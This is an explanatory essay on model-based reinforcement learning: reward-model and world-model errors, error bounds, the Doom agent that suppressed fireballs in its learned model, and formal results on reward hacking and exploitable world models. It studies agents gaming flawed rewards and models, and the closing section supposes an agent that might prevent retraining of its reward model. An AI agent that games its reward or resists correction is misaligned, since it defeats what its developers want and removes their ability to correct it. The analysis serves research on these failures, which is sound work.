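With γ = 0.99 and ε_rew = 0.01, the first term is 0.01/0.01 = 1. That is small compared with the return of 100 from earning a reward of 1 at every step, but larger than the return of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 from a single reward of 1 after 50 steps. If the reward model predicts 0.01 instead of 0 for each step of standing still, standing still forever has a predicted return of 1, so an agent that maximizes predicted return would stand still rather than pursue the single real reward.

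The second term is larger because errors in the predicted state build up. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L_f(1 + L_π) and adds at most ε_dyn. This state error also affects the predicted reward. With L_r = 1, L_π = 0.5 and L_f = 0.5, an ε_dyn of 0.01 contributes up to 5.8. Raising L_f to 0.6 increases this to 13.6. The bound holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, which roughly means that small differences between states must not grow faster than discounting shrinks them. Balancing a pole would usually break this condition, because a small tilt leads to a larger one.

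Timor and colleagues tested 150 artificial environments and 375 versions of a standard control problem with a quadratic reward, for a total of 525 configurations. In the closest cases, the actual gap reached 99.9 per cent of the bound. At the median, the bound was 286 times the gap in the artificial environments and 29 times the gap in the control problems. The overall median was about 65. At that ratio, the example above, with a possible gap of 1, would have a typical gap of about 0.015.

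The bound is loose partly because it assumes that the largest error occurs at every step. A reward model that misses one reward of 1 per episode has ε_rew = 1, so the bound allows a gap of 100 at γ = 0.99. The true gap from that error cannot exceed 1, but if that is the task's only reward, the gap is the entire return.

More data should reduce both the reward error and the world-model error, but not equally fast. In a simulated environment where randomly generated neural networks supplied the transitions and rewards, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of about 9 and the world-model error by a factor of only 1.3. The difference may arise because a reward is a single number, while a state has many components. But they measured average squared error, and every state in that environment carried some reward signal. Rare rewards may be much slower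 to learn, and the average error can be close to zero while the model still misses them.

### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Timor and colleagues show that random reward noise averages out in REINFORCE, a basic training method that DreamerV3 uses in its policy updates. REINFORCE makes an action more likely when high returns follow it. If each reward includes noise with an average of zero, drawn independently at every step, an action will look too good in some rollouts and too bad in others, so the expected policy update stays the same. The noise adds variance to the updates, but the upper bound on this extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts.

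Suppose two actions have true rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After 100 tries of each, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.14, so the worse action may well look better. After 10,000 tries of each, the standard error is about 0.014, and the first action is clearly ahead. If, instead of noise, there is a bias that adds 0.2 to every reward for the second action, that action will look better by 0.1 however many times the agent tries both. Over a fixed number of steps, a bias that is the same for every state and action does no harm.

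The theorem requires label noise that is fresh at every step, but a reward model's errors repeat. Once training has fixed the model's weights, it gives the same prediction every time a rollout reaches the same latent state. If it misses the reward for touching the bin, it misses that reward in every rollout, so imagining more rollouts would not help. The agent needs a better-trained reward model or, as in the revised DreamerV3, another way for the real rewards to reach the policy.

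When noise is the only problem, a developer can choose between a few accurate labels and many cheap ones. Timor and colleagues show that the best choice minimises the cost of the labels for one rollout multiplied by the variance of their noise. The most accurate labels available are therefore best if doubling the spending per rollout always cuts the variance by more than half, while cheap labels on more rollouts are better if it always cuts the variance by less than half.

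### Objective mismatch

A reward model with a lower average error can produce worse decisions. In the 300-step episode with a single reward of 1, a model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of about 0.003, but it gives every policy the same predicted return, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. A second model predicts the reward at the right step but adds 0.1 to every prediction. Its mean squared error is 0.01, about three times as high, but the constant error does not affect which policy is best, so the agent can learn to push the block into the bin.

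*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem in the context of world models. World models are trained to predict the data accurately, but their designers care about the behaviour they lead to, and a more accurate model can lead to worse behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers took a model trained for the task of balancing a pole on a cart and searched for changes to its last layer that would make the controller perform worse. The changes they found altered only about 1 per cent of the model's parameters and cut the controller's score from 176 to 98, while slightly improving the model's accuracy on its validation data.

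That experiment shows that an accurate model can lead to poor control, but ordinary training might rarely produce such a model. Lambert and colleagues therefore also compared model accuracy with the controller's score across 1,000 cart-pole models and 2,400 models of a running cheetah. Accuracy on data from the whole range of states showed no clear relation to the score. On data from expert behaviour, more accurate models tended to score higher, though with many exceptions.

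The mismatch arises because the agent's behavior determines which of the model's errors matter. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where a mostly accurate model is wrong, or may do well with an inaccurate model because it never visits the states where the errors are. The paper's method trains the policy and the world model on a single objective that rewards high return and penalizes transitions that look unrealistic. This objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true return, so increasing it raises the return the agent is guaranteed. The guarantee requires a classifier that separates real transitions from imagined ones as well as the data allow, which a trained network only approximates. The analysis also takes the reward function as given.

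Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, giving more weight to data near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory beforehand, and models trained on data too close to it did badly when the controller strayed from it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey, sorted the many remedies into categories and still described how best to learn a model as an open question.

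*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) treats the mismatch as unresolved in Dreamer-type agents. It argues that a model fitted closely to the agent's current behaviour is often good enough for a single task but becomes a disadvantage when the environment changes.

### Early failure and early success

The agent also influences what its reward model learns, because it collects the training data. If it starts out bad at the task, almost every label is low, and the reward model may generalise by predicting low rewards even for good actions the agent has hardly tried. The policy is then not trained to try those actions, so the labels stay low. The RoboDesk agent may have been caught in a loop like this after the first subtask.

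The opposite error can happen when an agent succeeds for a long time. Nearly all its recent reward labels are high, so the reward model may start to predict high rewards for bad states too. The policy then gets worse, because mistakes no longer lower its predicted return. New failures can correct the reward model, but only after they happen in the real environment.

Exploration reduces both problems by adding varied examples to the data, and DreamerV3 encourages it with a small bonus for unpredictable actions. A replay buffer helps too if it keeps old failures alongside recent successes. Dreamer 4 cannot gather new examples during training, but it penalizes the policy for departing from its imitation of human players, which limits how much misleading predictions can change the policy.

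## Training the reward model on states the world model invents

Dreamer's reward model missed rewards that were in its training data. But a flawed world model can generate states that never occur in the real environment, and no real experience shows what reward those states should have. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) proposed a way to choose these rewards when the world model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the environment exactly, however much data it learns from.

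### A ball on the rim

Suppose an agent can throw a ball at a basket or do nothing. Throwing gives a reward of −1, and two steps later the ball lands in the basket, which gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the return from throwing is −1 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1, and the return from doing nothing is 0.

The world model predicts everything correctly except the ball's final position, which is slightly too high. The ball appears to rest on the rim, which never happens in the real game. The true reward function checks whether the ball is inside the basket, so it gives the imagined picture a reward of 0. A planner that uses this function calculates a return of −1 for throwing and never throws.

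A reward model trained on real pictures could give the rim picture any reward, depending on how it extrapolates. More real pictures would not determine this reward, since none of them shows a ball on the rim. For planning, the best reward is 10, because the world model produces this picture exactly when a real ball would land in the basket.

Talvitie's example is Shooter, a simplified video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The reward is -1 for each shot, 10 for a hit, and 20 for a hit in the middle of a target. The world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to include the bullet under a target, the model predicts a misshapen explosion that never appears in the real game.

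State values have a similar problem, because an agent cannot visit an impossible state to learn its value. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020) found evidence that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states can mislead the policy. They avoid such updates by using a world model that predicts backwards, from a state to the ones before it.

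### Pairing imagined states with real rewards

Talvitie's method trains the reward model on the world model's mistakes. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a starting state. Half the time, this is a state that the agent reaches under its current plan. Most of the others come from an exploration set, which should cover the states that a good policy would visit.
2. Run the same random actions from that state in the real environment and in the world model.
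3. At each step, store the imagined state and the action together with the reward that the real environment gives at that moment.
4. Retrain the reward model on these examples, giving later steps less weight according to the discount factor, and make a new plan.

In the ball game, the third step stores the rim picture with a reward of 10. Once the reward model has learned this, the planner calculates the correct return of 7.1 for throwing.

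The procedure extends Hallucinated DAgger-MC, which *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) introduced for problems with a known reward function. DAgger, short for "Data Aggregator", is an earlier algorithm that gathers training data in the states each new plan reaches. MC stands for Monte Carlo and refers to a simple planner that tries each possible first action, continues with random actions in many imagined rollouts, and picks the first action with the highest average return. "Hallucinated" means that the world model also trains on its own imagined states. It receives a flawed picture as input and the real next picture as the target, so it can learn to recover from its errors.

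This kind of training can also make a world model worse. If a target has vanished from the imagined picture but not the real one, the correction teaches the model that targets appear out of nowhere. In one test, performance collapsed as the training rollouts got longer, even though the model could represent the game exactly. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in video world models for robots, where training on self-generated frames kept the video plausible but made it follow the robot's actions less closely.

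The theory behind Hallucinated DAgger-MC avoids this feedback by using a separate world model for each step of a rollout. In the experiments, Talvitie used one world model for all steps but trained it on only the first one or two steps of each rollout. The reward model could train on whole rollouts because its predictions do not affect the next imagined state.

### The error bound

Let s_t be the real state at step t, z_t the imagined state at the same step, R the true reward function and R̂ the reward model. If both rollouts use the same actions a_t, the average error in the predicted return over T steps is at most

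E[ |R(s₁,a₁) − R̂(z₁,a₁)| + γ|R(s₂,a₂) − R̂(z₂,a₂)| + … + γ^(T−1)|R(s_T,a_T) − R̂(z_T,a_T)| ]

where E denotes the average over starting states, actions and imagined rollouts. Talvitie calls this quantity the hallucinated reward error. The bound holds because the two returns differ by the sum of the differences at each step, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes.

The usual bound adds the reward model's error in real states to a penalty for every wrong imagined state, as though each had the worst possible reward error. Talvitie proves that the new bound is never larger. In the ball game with paired rewards, the new bound is zero even though the world model gets the end of every throw wrong. The bound by Timor and colleagues can't describe this case because it compares the learned reward with a true reward that has a definite value in every state.

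The formula has no term for the world model's accuracy, but a bad world model can still make the error impossible to remove. Suppose throws from nearby go in and throws from far away miss, but the world model produces the same picture of the rim after both. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, the predicted reward for that picture with the lowest squared error is 5. Both throws then have a predicted return of 3.05, while the true returns are 7.1 from nearby and −1 from far away.

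Following the simple planner's plan loses at most 4/(1 − γ) times the average error in predicted return, plus a term for the planner's own limitations. The multiplier is 40 at γ = 0.9, so even a small error allows a large loss of return. Talvitie shows that the method produces good policies in the long run if the exploration set is suitable, the planner's own error is small, both learning algorithms do nearly as well as their best fixed model, and some available reward model has low error on the imagined states. These conditions don't require an accurate world model. The method may still miss the best combination of the two models, because it trains the world model without accounting for the effect on the reward model.

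### Three versions of Shooter

Talvitie tested the true reward function, which checks for explosions at the target positions, and two reward models. One model was trained on real states and the other on imagined states paired with real rewards. Both could represent the true reward exactly, so differences between them came from their training. The planner used 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for each action, and Talvitie averaged the results over 50 trials.

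The table shows how the three reward functions performed with Hallucinated DAgger-MC.

| Version of the game | True reward function | Trained on real states | Trained on imagined states |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model can be exact | slightly worse than DAgger-MC | better than the true reward | about as good as DAgger-MC |
| Middles of the targets move unpredictably for the model | worst of the three | better than the true reward | best |
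| Pixel patch too small | fails | poor | about as good as planning with a perfect model |

DAgger-MC, which trains its world model only on real states, did about as well as planning with a perfect model in the first version. It failed in the other two versions, although pairing let it beat random play when the targets' centers moved.

The third version is the clearest test of the method. The world model could not draw the explosions correctly, so the true reward function did not detect hits in imagined rollouts. Training the world model on its own states made the rollouts more stable but did not correct the explosions, though the paired rewards did not depend on correct explosions.

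The reward model trained on real states beat the true reward function because it happened to generalise to the world model's slightly wrong pictures. Talvitie calls this coincidental, since nothing in ordinary training makes the reward model generalise that way. The experiments cover one small game with a linear reward model, so they show that the effect can be large but not how common it is.

### Random outcomes

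The guarantees require a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result in the same state. Talvitie illustrates the reason with a coin toss in which heads brings a reward of 1 and tails 0. Even a perfect world model produces heads in half the cases where the real coin shows tails. Pairing each imagined face with the real reward therefore gives both faces an average reward of 0.5, and a planner that could turn the coin over would predict no gain from turning tails into heads.

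The two rollouts can also diverge in a deterministic environment if the policy reacts to what it observes, because it may choose different actions in the real and imagined states. The guarantees therefore cover only "blind" rollouts, whose actions do not depend on the state. This includes random actions but excludes Dreamer's policy. Talvitie argues that assuming determinism is less restrictive than it sounds, since Atari games are deterministic and only look random to a player who can't model them fully.

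MuZero, which came a year after the 2018 paper, uses a similar pairing. Schrittwieser and colleagues run its model along the actions of a recorded game and train the reward predicted after k imagined steps to match the one received after k real steps. This training also changes the hidden states. Later work found related difficulties with randomness in MuZero's value predictions. *λ-models* (2023) proves that learning the model and value function together gives biased results in random environments, even if the model could represent the environment exactly. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proposes corrections to this kind of training.

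### Using recorded episodes

Talvitie's method has to reset the real environment to chosen states, which is easy in a video game and difficult with a robot. Training on recorded episodes, as MuZero does, avoids the resets but limits training to the actions taken in those episodes. Some agents don't use pairing. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a classifier learns to recognise success from the states in demonstrations, and the robot's policy then trains on the classifier's outputs for imagined states.

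*Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian et al., 2026) added pairing to an agent based on DreamerV3. Starting from recorded states, the world model predicts 15 steps using the recorded actions, and the reward model trains on the imagined states paired with the recorded rewards. The agent had to find targets in mazes, including targets it had seen earlier but could no longer see.

| Mean return | Small memory maze | Large memory maze | Second maze environment |
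|---|---|---|---|
| Without pairing | 19.1 | 23.4 | 18.1 |
| With pairing | 19.7 | 19.0 | 20.8 |
| With pairing, and target positions given to the reward model | 25.2 | 30.4 | 21.8 |

Pairing alone made no clear difference in the small memory maze, hurt performance in the large one and improved it in the third environment. Giving the reward model the remembered position of the target, updated as the agent moved, produced large gains in both memory mazes. Correct labels may help little if the imagined state lacks the information that determines the reward. But Li and colleagues did not test the target positions without pairing, so the gains could depend on using both.

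Parallel rollouts can also measure reward errors without retraining. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) took the actions a Dreamer-type agent chose in imagined rollouts and ran them in the real simulator. Across four control tasks, the imagined rollouts systematically overestimated the reward. The imagined states tended to drift towards familiar ones, even when the simulated body was doing something else.

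Pairing handles this kind of error badly. Suppose a walker has fallen over, but the world model shows it upright. The paired example gives the upright state a reward of 0, although its true reward is 1. If a quarter of the training examples for that state come from such rollouts, the fitted reward is 0.75, which is too low for a walker that is actually upright. A ball on the rim causes no such conflict, because real rollouts never contain that picture.

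### States that a search would find

Talvitie's planner optimises only the first action and then acts at random, so its rollouts resemble the ones that trained the reward model. A stronger planner searches for entire action sequences with high predicted reward. Suppose one random sequence in 10,000 leads to an imagined state whose reward the model overestimates by 100. This adds only 0.01 to the average error, and a planner that averages 50 random rollouts will rarely encounter it. PlaNet searches through 10,000 sequences, so it has a good chance of finding and choosing such a sequence.

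Retraining after each new plan helps only partly, because the plan determines many of the starting states but the actions that follow are still random. To find the bad sequence before the planner does, someone would have to search deliberately for states that the reward model scores incorrectly.

### Rewards by convention

Other researchers handle broken rollouts differently. Jeon and colleagues test robot policies in a video world model and score the videos with a vision-language model. If a robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes because of a world-model error, a yes-or-no score would count the attempt as a failure, so they use a scale from 0 to 5 that gives credit for progress before the error. *World-Gymnast* (2026) keeps a yes-or-no score but states in the vision-language model's prompt that the video may contain artifacts. *HaWMPO* (2026) compares generated videos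 with real footage of the same actions, trains a model to predict how unreliable a video is, and uses that prediction to adjust the imagined reward.

These conventions concern a form of reward unidentifiability that matters only inside the planner. Two reward functions that differ only in the reward they give to a ball resting on the rim lead to the same best behaviour in the real game. The difference matters to a planner only because its world model generates that picture, and which reward is useful for the picture depends on the world model. If another world model drew a ball on the rim after every miss, the same picture should have a reward of 0.

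Pairing therefore adds no information about what anyone wants. Lava is a possible state, so the Lavaland robot could learn lava's reward this way only by driving onto lava and receiving a correct label.

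## The Doom agent that exploited its own model, and whether every planner does

Talvitie's planner chose one action and then acted at random, so it rarely reached the imagined states where its reward model was least accurate. An agent trained to maximize its score in an imagined world can reach them much more often. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a level from the video game Doom. The agent found movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing, but this trick didn't work in the real game.

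### Training inside an imagined level

In the level, called Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who must dodge them. The game awards no points, so Ha and Schmidhuber used the number of time steps the player survives as the return. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The level counts as solved if the player survives an average of more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive episodes. The conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), uses the same rules.

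The agent's encoder compressed each image into 64 numbers. Its world model, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from step to step, predicted the next image's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Its controller, a table of 1,088 weights, turned the compressed image and the hidden state into an action.

The encoder and the world model learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. An evolutionary algorithm then improved the controller by testing variations of its weights in the world model and shifting the weights towards the variations that survived longest. The controller played the real game only after this training.

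In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired in some imagined episodes. When a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the world model's whole hidden state, as if a player could read the game's memory. The hidden state shapes what happens next in the imagined game, so evolution could favour movements that pushed that state towards a future without fireballs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, concludes that, in general, an agent trained in a world model optimises against the quirks of a neural network.

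### Imagined and real scores

The world model predicts the next step as a probability distribution made up of several bell curves. Different curves can represent different events, such as a monster firing or not firing. The program draws the next imagined step from this distribution, and a temperature setting, τ, controls how random the draw is.

The usual formula raises each event's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model gives a shot a probability of 10 per cent, the shot happens 10 per cent of the time at τ = 1, 13 per cent at τ = 1.15, about 1 per cent at τ = 0.5 and three times in ten billion at τ = 0.1.

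Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Temperature | In the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

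Random play survived for 210 steps in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard for 820.

The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures survived almost the whole episode in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Anyone who judged the controllers by their scores in the model would have picked one of these two. The controller trained at τ = 1.15 did best in the real game, where it survived longer than in the model.

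The failure at the lowest temperature, τ = 0.1, was simpler than the fireball trick. The monsters in the model never fire, whatever the player does, so nearly every controller survives and the score contains almost no information about dodging. In the early experiments, fireballs did form in the model, and the controller learned to get rid of them.

Added randomness helped with both problems. It let the model produce the less likely event, so monsters fired again. It also made exploits unreliable, because a trick that depends on a particular sequence of hidden states fails when a random draw changes the sequence. Over many rollouts, a controller therefore does better by dodging. Fireballs moved less predictably in the noisier model than in the real game, and the player sometimes died for no apparent reason, so the real game was easier for a controller that could survive in the model.

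Too much noise made the imagined game too hard to learn from. The controller trained at τ = 1.30 survived for less time on average than the one trained at 1.15, although its results varied less. Finding the best temperature also required tests in the real game, and the noise didn't correct the model's errors. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose alternating between real play and training, as Dreamer later did. The new episodes would give the model examples in which the controller's movements don't stop fireballs.

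### Correct reward, wrong dynamics

The Doom agent had no learned reward model. It received a reward of 1 for each step until the world model predicted its death, which is the correct reward while the player is alive. The error was mainly in the predicted dynamics, because the model predicted that monsters would hold their fire when monsters in the real game would have shot. The predicted deaths are the closest thing to a learned reward, since they determine when the rewards stop. But the agent's exploit prevented the fireballs, so it didn't require the model to miss a death when a fireball hit.

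Errors in a reward model can mislead a planner even when the world model is perfect. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has 10,000 possible states, and its world model predicts every transition correctly. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it picks up dirt, which it can do every ten steps because the flat keeps getting dirty. With γ = 0.99, cleaning has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5.

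The reward model is right in every state except one. When the robot is parked in the wardrobe, the model predicts a reward of 1 instead of 0. The robot can stay there indefinitely, so the planner expects a return of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100,

while the true return from staying is 0.

The reward model's average error over all states is 0.0001. If the robot never entered the wardrobe while collecting its training data, the error on that data is zero, and testing the model on more data of the same kind would not reveal the problem. From 20 steps away, the planner calculates a return of about 82 for driving to the wardrobe, nearly eight times the return from cleaning. It would still choose the wardrobe from more than 200 steps away. The error at the wardrobe reaches the bound ε/(1 − γ).

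The harm depends on the robot being able to stay in the wardrobe. If the door pushed it out after one step and getting back took 100 steps, repeated visits would have a predicted return of only about 1.6, and the robot would keep cleaning. A lower discount factor also reduces the harm. At γ = 0.9, the planner chooses the wardrobe only when the robot is within about 17 steps of it.

A short search has a similar effect. PlaNet plans 12 steps ahead, so its search would not reach a wardrobe 20 steps away, but it could still choose one three steps away. Dreamer's rollouts are also short, but its critic estimates the return beyond them, so it could learn to assign the wardrobe a value close to 100.

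### When two rewards disagree about policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy under an imperfect reward could make it worse under the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, the rewards rank the two policies in opposite order.

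Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward omits only the kitchen, the reward never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. If it also omits the bedroom, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is the opposite of the owner's ranking.

A reward that leaves out only the kitchen is no longer safe when the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and the bedroom, while another always cleans the attic and the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 99 per cent of the time. They score 2 and 1.99 under the robot's reward, but their true values to the owner are 2 and 2.99. The two rewards are therefore hackable, even among policies that are within 0.01 of the best under the robot's reward.

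Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the available policies include all small variations of some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight on each state and action is the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Two returns, viewed as functions of these counts, increase in the same direction only if they rank all policies identically. Otherwise, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because those sets still allow small changes to the policy.

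A partial guarantee is possible for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. For any reward, there is another that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, either by turning some preferences into ties or by breaking existing ties. A later paper found that this theorem must also exclude sets of policies whose visit counts all lie on a single line.

The definition is strict because it counts a reversal even if no learning algorithm would ever encounter the two policies, and it treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward often won't lead to hacking. They cite tests by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using learned rewards to train a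 policy in a safe setting, then checking that policy before deployment.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) give a less strict definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It starts from a reference policy, such as a cautious robot's current behaviour, and requires the imperfect reward to be correlated with the true one under that policy. The imperfect reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

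By this standard, the reward that omits the kitchen is harmless when the baseline is a robot that cleans one room, because maximising that reward still gets two rooms cleaned. The reward model that overrates the wardrobe is hackable if it meets the correlation condition, because even a careless cleaner does better than a parked robot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also proves that the rewards its method produces are not hackable in this sense.

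### Exploitable world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same idea to world models. It calls two transition models exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. In the Doom case, one policy dodges fireballs and the other moves in ways that suppress them. The second policy ranks higher in the learned model but lower in the real game.

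The paper proves that exploitation is possible for any imperfect world model whose errors change the ranking of policies, provided that the model doesn't give every policy the same value. As with reward hacking, the result requires the set of policies to include all small variations of some policy. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out exploitation, because those policies still meet this requirement.

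The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because a policy's return is not a weighted sum of transition probabilities. Changing one probability affects how often the agent reaches every later state. The new proof relies on the return being a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so that it changes smoothly with them. If the returns under the two models rise fastest in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other. If the directions always agree, the two models rank all policies identically.

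An unexploitable model can still be useless. In the Doom model at τ = 0.1, monsters never fire, so all policies survive for about the same time. If their survival times were exactly equal, no policy could score higher than another in the model but lower in the real game. The model would then be unexploitable by definition, but a controller trained on it would learn nothing about dodging.

Exploitation and hacking are linked in one direction. Suppose policy π has a higher return than π′ in the real environment but a lower return in the learned model. We can then construct a second reward that gives π′ the higher return in the real environment. For each state and action, this reward is the discounted number of times π′ takes that action there minus the discounted number for π. The original and second rewards form a hackable pair.

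Two rewards can be hackable even when no error in the world model can reverse a ranking of policies. Suppose one reward gives 1 for pressing a red button and the other gives 1 for pressing a blue one, wherever the agent is. At γ = 0.99, always pressing red has a return of 100 under the first reward and 0 under the second. World-model errors can't change these returns, because the returns don't depend on which states follow. So improving the world model cannot remove every kind of reward error.

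Even the partial guarantee that rewards have with finite sets of policies does not hold for world models in general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample and leaves open whether any simple conditions would guarantee a useful but unexploitable model.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

The paper also considers a weaker requirement, that a model not be ε-exploitable. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from reality, and their values differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of next states. If an agent slips on a floor 10 per cent of the time and the model predicts 9 per cent, the error there is 0.01.

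The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead future rewards matter. No reversal larger than ε can occur if this horizon is at most

H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.91. An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, so for the same tolerance its world model's error must be at most about 0.0001 in every state.

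A simpler but looser rule requires the horizon to be shorter than √(ε/δ). This allows reversals of up to about 100δ at γ = 0.9 and about 10,000δ at γ = 0.99. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the looser rule is useless because it gives 100, the largest possible return, whereas the exact formula gives about 50.

The model's worst error determines δ, even if it occurs in a state the agent never visits. If the model is completely wrong about one transition, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, barely more than one step. The result also covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

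The formula assumes the planner uses the true reward. In the wardrobe example, the world model is perfect, so δ is 0 and the safe horizon is infinite, yet the planner still chooses the wardrobe. The limit for reward errors grows more slowly with the horizon than the limit for world-model errors, but a reward model can be very wrong in a state that nobody labelled.

### Is a planner an adversary?

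These theorems show that bad pairs of policies almost always exist. Researchers disagree about how often a planner will find them.

On one view, a planner acts as an adversary to its own reward model because it responds only to the score. Reaching a strange state that the model scores incorrectly is often easier than doing the task well. In *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor says the adversarial pressure comes from "the system itself".

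Selecting the highest-scoring plan can by itself cause overestimates. Suppose all plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The highest score among three plans will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, and the highest among 10,000 by 3.85. Reward-model errors are rarely so regular, and a single large error, like the one for the wardrobe, can matter more than thousands of small ones.

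A common remedy is to keep training the reward model while the agent learns. When the agent exploits an error, people label the result correctly and the model trains on the new label. This would work for the wardrobe, since one harmless visit would provide a reward of 0.

Retraining the reward model comes too late if the first attempt is catastrophic. A capable agent can use its world model to form a plan it has never tried, so people may have no bad outcome to label until the agent carries it out. The plan might include preventing the retraining, because a corrected reward model would lead to behaviour that the current one scores poorly.

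This argument doesn't show how likely such an error is. A reward model might become accurate enough that its highest-scoring states are good, even if some errors remain elsewhere. People who expect problems think this is hard to achieve, because the model has to generalise correctly over every state the planner can reach.

### Diamonds and liemonds

The main objection to the adversary view comes from a thought experiment. Designers train an agent to make diamonds, but its learned value function scores real diamonds no higher than "liemonds", fake diamonds that are much easier to mass-produce. The question is whether a clever agent will fill the world with liemonds.

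An agent that compares all possible plans by score will probably choose one that exploits a flaw in its value function. But critics of the adversary view doubt that capable agents plan this way. During training, the agent was rewarded for real diamonds, which strengthened its tendency to think about where to find diamonds and how to make them. It never encountered a liemond, a fake diamond that its value function overrates, so training gave it no tendency to look for one. It also has no reason to treat finding a flaw in its value function as a useful step towards diamonds.

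When this agent uses a planner, it gives the planner goals such as "find a source of diamonds" rather than asking for the plan with the highest score. Researching how diamonds form or visiting a jeweller will probably lead to real diamonds. Success then strengthens those habits, so more of the plans the agent considers involve real diamonds.

On this account, a flaw in the agent's values is dangerous only if its learned thinking leads it towards that flaw. People may work this way, since they can pursue goals without first checking how they would judge every strange situation.

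Defenders of the adversary view reply that training removes only the flaws the agent can find in the training environment. Deployment can give it new materials, tools and opportunities, which may make a new kind of liemond possible. If the agent is good at finding new ways to achieve its goals, it may find that one too.

They compare it to a person who wants to save lives and thinks of preserving people's brains so that computers can simulate them later. The experience that gave the person their values included nothing like this. The person may still see it as a natural extension of saving lives, although someone else might think it misses the point.

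The two sides also disagree about what corrections change. If people label a liemond as bad, the value function learns from the label, but the agent's habit of trying unusual ideas may be unaffected. Suppose the agent finds a new flaw every 100 training steps and each correction takes 50. The habit is then repeatedly rewarded before the correction arrives. Critics answer that habits that produce real diamonds are rewarded much more steadily, so they should gradually become dominant.

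The Doom controller complicates the critics' argument. It was a small table of weights that did no planning while it played, so it could not have intended to find a flaw. The evolutionary algorithm searched during training and kept whatever worked in the imagined game. The critics assume that training rewarded real diamonds, but this controller was rewarded for surviving in the imagined game.

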